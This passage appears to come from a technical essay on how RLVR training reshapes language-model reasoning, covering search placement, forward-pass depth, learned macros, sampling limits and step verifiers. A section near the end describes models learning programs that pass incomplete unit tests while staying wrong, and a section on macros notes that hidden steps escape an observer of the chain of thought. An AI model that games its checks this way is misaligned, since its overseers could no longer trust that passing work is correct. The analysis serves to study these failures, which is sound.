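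Over the same checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. But they measured it on 128 problems, so the rise amounts to about three problems. They also took no measurement before training, and their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so they could have missed an earlier change. In Du and colleagues' experiment, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. A flat probe score also shows only that three kinds of arithmetic slip stayed about equally easy to detect. A model could learn a new way to choose its next step, or to decide when to go back, without changing how it represents a wrong sum.

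## Where the search goes when it is trained into the model

After RLVR, a model often solves on its first attempt a problem that used to take many samples and a verifier. Either the trained model now searches while it writes, or training has stored what a search would find.

### Three places to search

A program can search across samples by running the model many times. Each attempt starts from scratch, so the model can't build on a failed one, but the program can run thousands at once. Within one chain of thought, the model can propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another, using what it found in earlier attempts. To search within one forward pass, the network's layers would have to represent several options and compare them before the model writes its next token.

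| Place of the search | What it costs | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Across many samples | A full response per attempt, plus a check of each | Every candidate, every verdict and the code that decides between them |
| Inside one chain of thought | Extra tokens, which the model has to write one after another | The options the model writes down, but not the computation that favours one of them |
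| Inside one forward pass | Nothing extra, since every token passes through the same number of layers | One token, unless the observer has tools for reading the network's internal activity |

When people say that RLVR compresses a search into a single pass, they usually mean a single attempt, which can contain thousands of forward passes. In that case, the search has moved from a loop outside the model into the chain of thought, but some of it may or may not have moved further, into the individual forward passes.

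Response lengths give an idea of how many tokens are saved by training the search into the model. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen3-4B base model wrote an average of 3,248 tokens per response and its RLVR-trained version wrote 6,504. One response from the base model solved 10% of the problems. Sixteen responses, about 52,000 tokens per problem, solved 30% if a verifier picked out the correct answers. One response from the trained model solved 19% without a verifier, so training delivered nearly half the gain of the sixteen-sample search with an eighth of the tokens.

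### Trying again within one response

These longer responses look like searches. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the solutions to an AIME problem fall into two overlapping families. The base model missed the overlap, while the trained model checked for it and got the right answer. But words like "Wait" are weak evidence of checking, because in earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, suppressing such words shortened responses without lowering accuracy.

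A better test is whether a base model can already check its work and backtrack if something prompts it at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of base and trained models. They first used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by the kind of step each performed. They then found a steering vector for each category. Adding this vector to the base model's internal activity makes the model more likely to take that kind of step.

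In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models prefer different next tokens, the program uses the trained model's activations to choose the category of the next reasoning step, then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. If the hybrid performs as well as the trained model, the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only the ability to select when to use them.

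For four models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models whose training included imitating written reasoning, they closed about 11%. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the category at random in two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so it matters which step the model takes. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, and that imitation can teach it new ones.

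The average combines different results for small and large models. On the two harder sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed 83% or more of the gap for the two smaller models but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. This description may therefore miss much of what the larger models learned. The steering vectors were also trained on the reinforcement-trained model's token choices, so they may add some of that model's knowledge to the base model. And the limit of 2,048 tokens per response left little room for long searches.

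Changes in the network's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, support the same conclusion. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which heads were active in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during training. Training the model to imitate worked solutions activated many heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated fewer, and many of those became inactive again as the reward rose and fell.

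But it is unclear what these heads do. When Park and colleagues halved the activity of one group of heads that GRPO had strengthened, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, a drop of three problems out of 30, while the score on another mathematics benchmark rose from 56 to 63. In a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. A head that appears during training may help the model with some problems and hinder it on others.

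### Learning to backtrack from reward alone

Base models are trained on plenty of text in which people change their minds, so these experiments can't show whether reward could teach backtracking to a model that had never been trained on examples of it. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that reward can do this, at least for a very simple transformer.

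The task is to find a goal at the end of one branch of a hidden tree. At each step the model sees only where it is and whether it has reached a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. The episode ends if it tries an impossible move or repeats a move from the same place. The model earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, and it gets no examples of a search to learn from.

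Training starts with trees that have a single level of branches. From these the model learns to back out of dead ends and avoid branches it has already tried. It then learns from trees with two levels to leave a fork once it has tried every branch below it. Together these behaviors make up depth-first search, a standard procedure that follows one branch to its end before returning to the last fork with an untried option. One attention head finds the moves already made from the current position, and another detects failure and makes the model back up.

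The procedure also works on trees deeper than any in training. The trained model succeeds in both one-level and ten-level trees. With three branches at each fork, a model that chose all four moves with equal probability would find the goal in about 28% of one-level trees, but only about once in 220,000 attempts in ten-level trees.

If the reward shrinks with every step, and the goal is in some branches more often than in others, the model also learns to try the more likely branches first. We would want a mathematician with several possible methods to do something similar.

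The proof depends on strong simplifications. Yang and colleagues fixed most of the network's connections at zero before training, and their environment labels every dead end. A language model trying to prove a theorem has to recognize dead ends by itself. It has also been pretrained, which should make backtracking easier to learn but makes it harder to tell whether the backtracking came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

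In this proof, each forward pass does little searching. It looks up the record of past moves, which serves as the memory of the search, and chooses the next move. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) reports a similar result for a network that reads a graph and writes out its route, including any backtracking. Two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search. The network learned from carefully chosen examples of searches rather than from reward, but the result confirms that a very shallow network can carry out a long search if it can write down each step.

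### How far one forward pass can look ahead

A transformer can do far fewer consecutive steps of computation when it doesn't write out intermediate results. During a forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token in the text. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write some of it down.

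Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another between two points where a person could read the result. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the sums. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

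Each unit is a single operation such as an addition, so 11,662 of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning. The limit also grows slowly, increasing 2.6 times when the number of parameters increases 27 times. By comparison, a response of 6,500 tokens lets a model run 6,500 forward passes in sequence.

RLVR changes a network's weights but adds no layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Because ordinary reinforcement learning and distillation add no layers, this measure stays the same under both. They also found that it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. Training could make better use of the available depth, but any search within a forward pass would still have to fit into the existing layers.

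In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how much of this depth models learn to use. They used a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model gets a list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one path, and has to name the first point on that path. All the first points look alike, so the model has to trace the connections, and it must do this without writing out any steps. Xu and colleagues trained each model on paths of one fixed length and graded only the final answer.

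A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by putting solved examples in its prompt, reached seven. The standard was generous, since a model got credit for a given number of steps if it reliably beat chance with any of the tested numbers of paths.

Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some models trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Such models could therefore carry out an eight-step calculation that they could not discover from the final answers alone. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backtracking instead, the models solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

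Theory also suggests that the models had enough layers to go beyond five steps. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can implement a search that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so ten layers would allow 129 steps. The number of steps roughly doubles with each added layer because the network can combine the results of earlier layers. If each point's representation records what is reachable within two steps, the next layer can join those records to cover four.

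Real training can find this kind of method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes trained transformers that store, for each point, the set of points reachable from it, and merge these sets from layer to layer. The models learned this only with the right training data, and they still struggled on larger graphs regardless of model size, even when they could write intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers traced at least 15 steps in one forward pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The transformers learned a step from the short problems and could then repeat it.

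RLVR training sets also mix easy and hard problems, so the five-step result does not rule out deeper searches within a forward pass. But a model that can write out its steps has an easier way to earn the same reward. Training puts more pressure on the model to move work into the forward pass when tokens are limited.

### Recall or search

A model can also answer at once because it remembers the answer. In the earlier example of factoring 8,633, one model might have stored 89 × 97, while another tries the primes in order until 89 works. Both give the right answer, but if we ask them to factor 8,383, the first has nothing to recall, and the second finds 83 × 101 after trying 22 primes that fail.

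To tell recall from search, we could test the model on new problems that are no harder to search but whose answers it can't have stored. Recall should fail on them, while a search should work about as well as before. The AIME 2025 results of Wen and colleagues partly meet this test, because the model could not have seen those problems in pretraining, though it may still have recalled a suitable method.

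Chess is a cleaner case. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through huge numbers of possible sequences of moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes earlier transformers that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached grandmaster level without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested one such network, with 9 million parameters, on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorized openings are useless.

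The network's rating fell from 2,054 in ordinary fast chess to 1,539. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player 515 points behind would expect to score about 5% against the stronger player. A large part of the network's skill thus depended on familiar positions. But 1,539 is much better than random play, so the network had also learned something more general. The two ratings may not be strictly comparable, since they come from different forms of the game. Unfamiliar positions could also hurt a network that does look ahead, if it misjudges the positions it reaches.

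Looking inside a network can help separate these explanations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, without its usual search program. Leela's training follows the AlphaZero method of learning from tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing that activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose, so the network was using this information.

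Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and represents more than one line of play, though the extent varies greatly between positions. This shows that training on a search can produce some look-ahead in a single forward pass, but not that the tree search itself moved into the network.

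A network that can look ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in the chess network Leela, learned expectations about good moves can override look-ahead. The network may therefore calculate the right continuation and still play the move that usually works in similar positions.

Some models solve problems without recalling answers or searching for them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the task of deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly when no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. If most of the training examples are within that limit, the model learns the exact method. Examples beyond it push the model towards the shortcut of counting each point's connections.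 That shortcut can work on unseen graphs, so success on new problems shows that the model isn't recalling stored answers, but doesn't prove that it is searching.

The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative. When Xu and colleagues tested their trained models on longer paths than those in training, most of the wrong answers were points further along the correct path. The models had started to trace the path back from its end but had stopped too soon. A model relying on memory would not be expected to favor points on the correct path.

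### A controlled test of new shortcuts

A model that searches can store some of what it finds and use it in later searches. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this in an artificial language simple enough for them to check every step the model wrote.

The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more short strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. No two expansions are the same, so each can contract to only one letter. Starting from a, three expansions give qs, then nds, then ndiq. Three contractions undo them, turning ndiq into qiq, then qs, then a.

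Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each step applied one rule, and the chains had no goal. They then used GRPO to train the model to contract a long string back to the letter it came from, writing the steps in at most 256 tokens. The reward depended on whether the lines were in the right format, followed on from each other and ended in the right letter, but not on whether each step obeyed the rules, so the model could earn it with steps that broke them.

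The difficulty levels depend on the token limit. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within 256 tokens. At level 2, such a solution is one step too long to fit, and at level 3 it is two steps too long. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test added two harder levels.

Even with 1,024 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems: ten of the 16 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts.

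It did so by producing two kinds of longer steps that had not appeared in pretraining. A macro step applies two or more rules in sequence, such as turning `qiq` straight into `a` without writing `qs`. A parallel step applies separate rules at the same time, such as turning `ndiq` into `qs`.

These steps appeared late in training. At first the model only became better at applying single rules. Macro steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500. Parallel steps became common later still. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing macros it had found earlier.

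Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses the same way but keeps only the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many new kinds of step, but a large share of them broke the rules.

The difference comes from what each method does with failed attempts. Suppose that two of four responses succeed, and that an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model the shortcut along with the useful steps around it. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the shortcut less likely because the shortcut is more common in them than in the successes. The two methods would push the model in the same direction given unlimited samples and very small updates,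 but they behave differently with the four responses per problem that the experiment used.

Pretraining also mattered. Models that had rarely seen several contractions in a row did not reliably develop macros, even when their total share of contractions matched that of a model that did. None of the models had seen a macro in pretraining, but the successful ones had seen the sequences of steps that a macro replaces.

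A letter string such as qiq always contracts the same way, so the small model might have memorized useful strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using unfamiliar symbols for the operations and new variable names in every problem. A short stage of supervised training taught the model to remove one logic gate at a time. GRPO then trained it to simplify whole circuits within 128 tokens.

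Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but it rarely solved larger ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro and no invalid steps.

The model could use the macros in new cases, within limits. Training had required two macros, and the model used them correctly on all 42 circuits where they applied, each time with different variables. It also used a closely related macro, which training had never required, on seven of nine circuits. It never used a fourth simplification, which had a different structure, although 11 circuits allowed it.

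### How shorter solutions extend reach

These results count against the claim that RLVR never expands the range of problems a model can solve, because the trained models solved problems that their starting models failed to solve even with far more attempts. The results also fit the view that pretraining supplies the basic steps, since each macro combines steps the model already knew. Learning to combine familiar steps better can therefore be enough for a model to solve new problems.

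The token limit explains how. If each line of working takes 25 tokens, a model limited to 256 tokens can write ten lines. It can then solve problems that need ten rules if it applies one rule per line, or twenty if it averages two. Shorter solutions also give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If it gets each line right 95% of the time, it completes a twenty-line solution 36% of the time and a ten-line solution 60% of the time.

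Compression can also make the search smaller. A problem with three options at each of twelve steps has 531,441 possible sequences. If macros halve the number of steps but double the options at each one, 46,656 sequences remain, less than a tenth as many. The model can then use the tokens it saves to check its work or try another approach.

With a larger token limit, the pretrained model might have solved the harder problems one rule at a time. The experiment kept the limit fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain. But the pretrained model also failed six of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit, which suggests that the limit was not its only difficulty. Practical systems also have token limits, and a model that uses fewer tokens per step can solve longer problems within them.

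Macros also move a little work from the chain of thought into the forward pass. A model that turns qiq directly into a doesn't write down qs, so an observer no longer sees that step. The model may just be applying a learned rule rather than searching internally. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models have trouble learning long hidden calculations in one go. With macros, a model can learn them more gradually, by combining two steps into one and then building on the result.

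## How much a loop of attempts and checks can gain

The model that learned macros went on to solve problems that its pretrained version failed in a thousand attempts. But it could learn them only because some of its attempts at easier problems succeeded. RLVR needs successes to work on, which suggests a limit to what it can gain. The argument for a limit has four premises:

1. The model learns only from responses that it samples itself.
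2. A group of responses with no correct answer teaches it nothing.
3. Training makes a correct response more likely once it appears, but it can't reward a response that never appears.
4. Practice on other problems doesn't help with a problem the model never solves.

If all of these are true, the loop can teach the model to solve only problems that the base model would solve at least once in roughly the number of attempts the training run makes at them. The claim about practice on other problems is the doubtful one.

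### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the training program samples 16 responses at a time. The chance that a group contains a correct response is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. On average, the program would need to sample about 625 groups on this problem to get one with a correct response to reward.

A training run may make far fewer attempts than that at a problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The run had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 responses per problem, so each of the 48,000 problems got about 34 responses on average. If p stayed at 0.0001, a problem would have about a 0.3% chance of producing at least one success in the whole run. p would have to be about 0.02 for that chance to reach 50%.

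One measure of a model's coverage is the expected number of attempts it needs to answer a problem correctly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average this number over all problems, so a few hard problems can dominate it. If a model has a 0.5 chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 0.001 chance of solving another, the average is 501 attempts. When a perfect verifier picks the best of N responses to each problem, the failure rate is at most this average divided by N. Drawing 10,020 responses per problem therefore guarantees a failure rate of 5% or less, though an exact calculation shows that about 2,300 are enough.

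A better algorithm could choose its attempts instead of relying on chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this can reduce the number of verdicts needed but not the number of samples. In their simplified setting, the reward depends on a limited number of features of the response. A learner that submits varied and informative responses can work out which features the verifier rewards from relatively few verdicts. But it still has to produce a response with those features, and the base model's coverage sets a minimum for the number of samples this takes. This kind of exploration is therefore most useful when each verdict is expensive, such as when a person has to give it.

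### Repeating the training on one problem

As explained earlier, each ideal round of training multiplies the odds of success by a factor w, so two rounds have the same effect as one round with w². Huang, Jiang and colleagues give the result of t exact rounds as

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A single round would give the same result if the penalty for drift were t times smaller. Repeated training on one problem is therefore just stronger sharpening.

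In theory, a few rounds could make even a one-in-a-trillion answer common, but a real run has to sample a correct answer before it can make that answer more likely, so the sampling budget limits the gain. Training on a single problem can help a model solve it only by making a rare answer common enough to appear within the tester's number of attempts. Any further gain has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

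Real training can also do worse than the ideal. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best response in at least about one attempt in six. They apply REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO descends. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response first falls almost to zero, and progress stalls for a very long time. Sampling the base model and checking the results would have found the best response within a few attempts.

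This collapse can't happen on a single problem with a pass-or-fail verifier, because the average reward there is the success rate. It can happen only when the verifier gives partial credit, which lets a mediocre response crowd out the best one, or when training on several problems changes the same weights in conflicting ways. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a strong drift penalty prevents the collapse if the program keeps resetting the reference to the current model and solves each round accurately enough. On most problems, the model then still gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

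### Learning that carries over

Practice on one problem can help with another because the model uses the same weights for both. Cheng and colleagues describe this mathematically by splitting a response into the choice of a strategy and its execution. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that training changes the probability of strategy z on a new problem x′ as follows:

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × Π [π(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

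The product runs over the training problems xᵢ. Each fraction is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on xᵢ, and the exponent cᵢ measures how much the new problem resembles xᵢ in the network's representation.

Suppose there are only two strategies, and training raises the rarer one from 1% to 50% on one problem, which multiplies its odds there by 99. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, its odds are multiplied by the square root of 99, or about ten. If three such training problems each have a similarity of 0.5 to the new one, the odds are multiplied by nearly a thousand. A strategy the model would have tried once in 10,000 attempts at the new problem now appears in 9% of them, although the model never solved that problem in training.

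Under the formula, training can also make the model worse at the new problem. If the training problems favour the other strategy, the strategy needed for the new problem becomes even rarer, and its probability can fall to zero as the drift penalty approaches zero.

Cheng and colleagues observed both gains and losses. On BoxNet, a puzzle task outside the mathematics training set, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. But most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model scored higher than the base model with one attempt and lower with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

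They also used a language model to sort responses by strategy, taking 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, averaging 2.66 against the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem about patterns that occur close together, the base model compared every pair of occurrences in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of its 16.

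Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, 44% of samples that size would not include it. Cheng and colleagues' own explanation requires only that the model change how often it chooses existing strategies. Those changes are still enough to undermine the argument for a limit, because they can bring a problem within reach before the model has ever solved it.

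### Twenty steps at even odds

Some readers of Yue and colleagues' paper objected that one can learn little about long tasks by sampling a base model. Their example was the twenty-step task described earlier, which a model completes about once in a million attempts if it gets each step right half the time.

Now suppose that a verifier checks every step and the model may try each step up to seven times. The model gets any one step right with probability 1 − 0.5^7, or 99.2%, and all twenty with probability about 85%. This takes at most 140 attempts in total, and about 37 on average.

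The model is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often the verifier checks the work. If it checks every L steps, and the model repeats each stretch until it passes, the expected number of step attempts is 20 × 2^L:

| Steps between checks | Expected step attempts to finish the task |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 21 million |
| 10 | 20,480 |
| 5 | 640 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 |

RLVR with a check only on the final answer corresponds to the top row. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 65,000 would contain a success. Until a success occurs, an attempt with 19 correct steps gets the same zero reward as one that goes wrong at the first step, so the model can't learn which steps were good. Training on shorter tasks could make the steps reliable enough for the model to sometimes complete the long task, but an outcome reward on the long task alone would almost never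 give the model a success to learn from.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a more general version for a simple language model that learns only its last layer. A correct response consists of N tokens, each chosen from k options. On problems where the base model does no better than guessing, learning from outcome rewards can take on the order of k^N calls to the verifier. If the verifier checks every token, the number is closer to N × k. With ten options and 20 tokens, checking every token reduces the number of calls from 10^20 to 200, ignoring factors common to both.

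No other algorithm with the same access to the base model and the verifier could do much better in the worst case, where each problem has exactly one acceptable response, token for token. But most real problems have many correct solutions, which makes a first success more likely.

In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulations, a model trained with outcome rewards still couldn't solve problems that the base model had almost no chance of solving, but token-by-token rewards improved its performance on them. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500. The trained model did better on much of the benchmark, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. Because the number of samples was finite, this result doesn't rule out very rare success.

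### Where step checks come from

A useful step check should estimate how likely the model is to finish correctly from that point, not just spot mistakes. This probability is called the value of the partial answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling whole answers to a task of H steps can take 2^H attempts, even when no single step needs more than about two. When exact values guide each step, the amount of sampling grows only in proportion to H.

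Exact values are usually intractable to compute. A common substitute is to let the model finish a partial answer many times, record how often it succeeds, and train a second model to predict the results. In the twenty-step task, a hundred completions have a 54% chance of including a success if they start with seven steps left, but only about a 0.01% chance if they start from the beginning. The estimates are therefore least informative early on, where guidance would help the search most.

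An unreliable step check can still help a great deal if the final check is sound. Suppose the step check accepts every correct step but also lets through 5% of the wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted steps are then correct, and all twenty are correct only 38% of the time. If the model starts again whenever the final check catches a failure, it finishes after about 100 step attempts on average. Even if the step check lets through 20% of wrong steps, the average is about 1,300 attempts, compared with 21 million without a step check.

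Backtracking makes imperfect checks more useful. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a check whose scores arrive one step late. Each score comes too late to help the model choose a step, but it can still show that the step was a mistake. Their algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree of partial answers by adding or erasing steps. They prove that for a broad class of scoring errors, VGB's accuracy does not get worse as answers get longer.

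Some scoring errors make every search method slow. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, sampling time grows exponentially with the length of the answer unless the Bellman error is small. The Bellman error is the gap between the score of a partial answer and the average score one step later. Small discrepancies at each step can add up over a long answer, leaving the early scores far from the true values.

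### How high the ceiling is

One reply to the twenty-step example is that the gains still have a limit, even if that limit is exponentially higher. If training only makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, the gains will stop once every step is reliable, and the model will still fail any task that includes a step it never takes.

Suppose 19 of the 20 steps in the example still succeed half the time, but the remaining one succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With a check after every step, the expected number of attempts rises from 40 to 10,038, which is still practical. If that step succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the task becomes hopeless. The difficulty of the task depends mainly on its hardest step when every step is checked, but on the product of all the steps' success rates when only the final result is checked.

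But the hardest step may become easier during training. Cheng and colleagues' formula shows that training on related problems can make a rare step more common, so the model can use it in attempts that would previously have failed. The ceiling measured on the base model would then underestimate what training could achieve.

A model limited to familiar steps could still solve very hard problems. Every proof in a formal system applies a small set of rules, and every program combines ordinary instructions. A mathematician may make a discovery using only steps that a student could follow. The difficulty is finding the right sequence among enormously many possible ones, and for that the model needs some way to tell which partial solutions are promising. For many tasks, the quality of the checks may therefore limit progress before the supply of steps does.

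### Why AlphaGo Zero was not held to its start

AlphaGo Zero began with random play in 2017 and became stronger than any human player. In the same year, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber proposed a similar method, expert iteration, and tested it on the board game Hex. In both methods, a network learns to imitate an expert, which is a tree search. If a loop could only make a starting policy's good games more frequent, neither method should have got far, because random play almost never produces a strong game.

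AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so one side won every game, even when both played badly. It therefore never had the problem of groups of attempts with no success. A player could improve by being slightly better than its current opponent, and the opponent improved along with it.

Tree search also gave the network a target to learn from at every position, because the search usually found a better move than the network did alone. A 200-move game thus produced 200 targets in addition to the final result.

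A Go player has at most 362 options on a turn, and AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to its network's move probabilities so that the search would sometimes explore low-probability moves. The rules of the game then determined exactly who won.

Some language tasks partly meet these conditions. Mathematics problems with known answers have a reliable final check, and good unit tests come close to one. A program can also return to any point in a text and try a different continuation, as a tree search returns to an earlier board position.

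Self-play automatically adjusted the difficulty to the player's skill, but a mathematics problem is fixed. A weak model fails a hard problem every time, so developers have to supply problems of suitable difficulty. There are also far more options at each step. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and there is no complete list of possible next ideas in a proof. The search has to rely on the base model to generate sensible options, so it is likely to miss those the base model would rarely generate.

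Formal proof languages are more like Go, because software can check each step exactly. But a prover could derive true statements forever without getting closer to proving the theorem, so it still needs an estimate of progress. RLVR on a fixed set of problems, with a check only at the end, lacks most of what allowed AlphaGo Zero to improve far beyond its starting point.

### Loops without a verifier

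RLVR can't reward answers that nobody can check. Christiano proposed iterated amplification for such tasks. It splits a question into smaller ones, combines their answers, and trains the model on the result. Every question yields a combined answer to learn from, even if the model would never have produced that answer by itself, so training doesn't have to wait for a first success.

The accuracy of the combined answers limits this loop. Suppose a person splits a question into five parts, all of which have to be right, and the model answers each part correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the combined answer is right 77% of the time. This is a gain if the model would have been right only 40% of the time when answering the whole question at once. But if the person then combines five such answers to answer a larger question, the result is right only 28% of the time. To keep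 improving over many rounds, the scheme needs a way to correct errors, such as having several copies of the model answer the same part by different methods.

The person also contributes in each round by deciding how to split the question. A model that improves by grading its own answers gets no new information from outside. In Huang and colleagues' account, such training works by narrowing the generator-verifier gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Once the model reliably gives the answer that its original self-assessment ranks highest, further training towards the same target brings no further gain, even if that answer is wrong.

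The loop can stop before the model is certain of a response. Huang and colleagues prove that once a single response has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding will always find it. All other responses together have less than half, so at each step the response's next token is more probable than all the alternatives combined.

Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that only samples the base model and evaluates its probabilities needs, in the worst case, samples in proportion to the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce a best response. They also show that deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement if the set of possible models has enough structure. But exploring this way requires solving a difficult optimization problem, and Foster and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether it can be solved efficiently, even for simple models.

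### Wrong answers that pass the check

A faulty verifier can do more damage than having no verifier. Unit tests, for example, cover only some inputs, so a program may pass by handling only those. If a model writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts and an incorrect one that passes the tests once in 100, only about 1% of the programs that pass are correct.

More training doesn't improve this proportion, because the ideal update multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. With w = 1,000, the pass rate rises from 1% to 91%, but the share of correct programs rises only to 0.9%. Drawing more samples and picking one that passes doesn't help either, since it collects more incorrect programs that pass along with more correct ones.

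The same flaw would hardly matter on an easy problem. If the model wrote a correct program half the time, 98% of the accepted programs would be correct. Verifiers therefore have to be more accurate on harder problems. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, nine out of ten accepted programs will be correct only if the verifier accepts a wrong one no more than about once in 90,000 attempts.

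The same sampling limit applies to rare tricks as to rare solutions, so a short training run will probably miss a trick that appears once in a million attempts. But the model will find the common tricks first, and they can block further progress. In the example, a second round of training would raise the pass rate to 99.99%. Almost every group of 16 would then contain only accepted programs, and the advantages in those groups would all be zero, so training would almost stop changing the model even though 99% of its programs were still wrong.

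## Pretraining as the source of competence

A verifier can only accept or reject what a model writes, so the correct answers that RLVR rewards have to come from the model. Many researchers conclude that pretraining supplies the skills and RLVR determines how reliably the model uses them. The strong version of this claim is that a model gains no new competence after pretraining. A weaker version allows that RLVR can produce new skills, but only by combining parts that pretraining supplied.

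The macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned are evidence against the strong form. The weak form is harder to test. Every proof consists of words that the model saw in pretraining, so if words count as parts, nothing could refute the weak form. To test it, researchers have to specify the parts in advance and leave some of them out of pretraining.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

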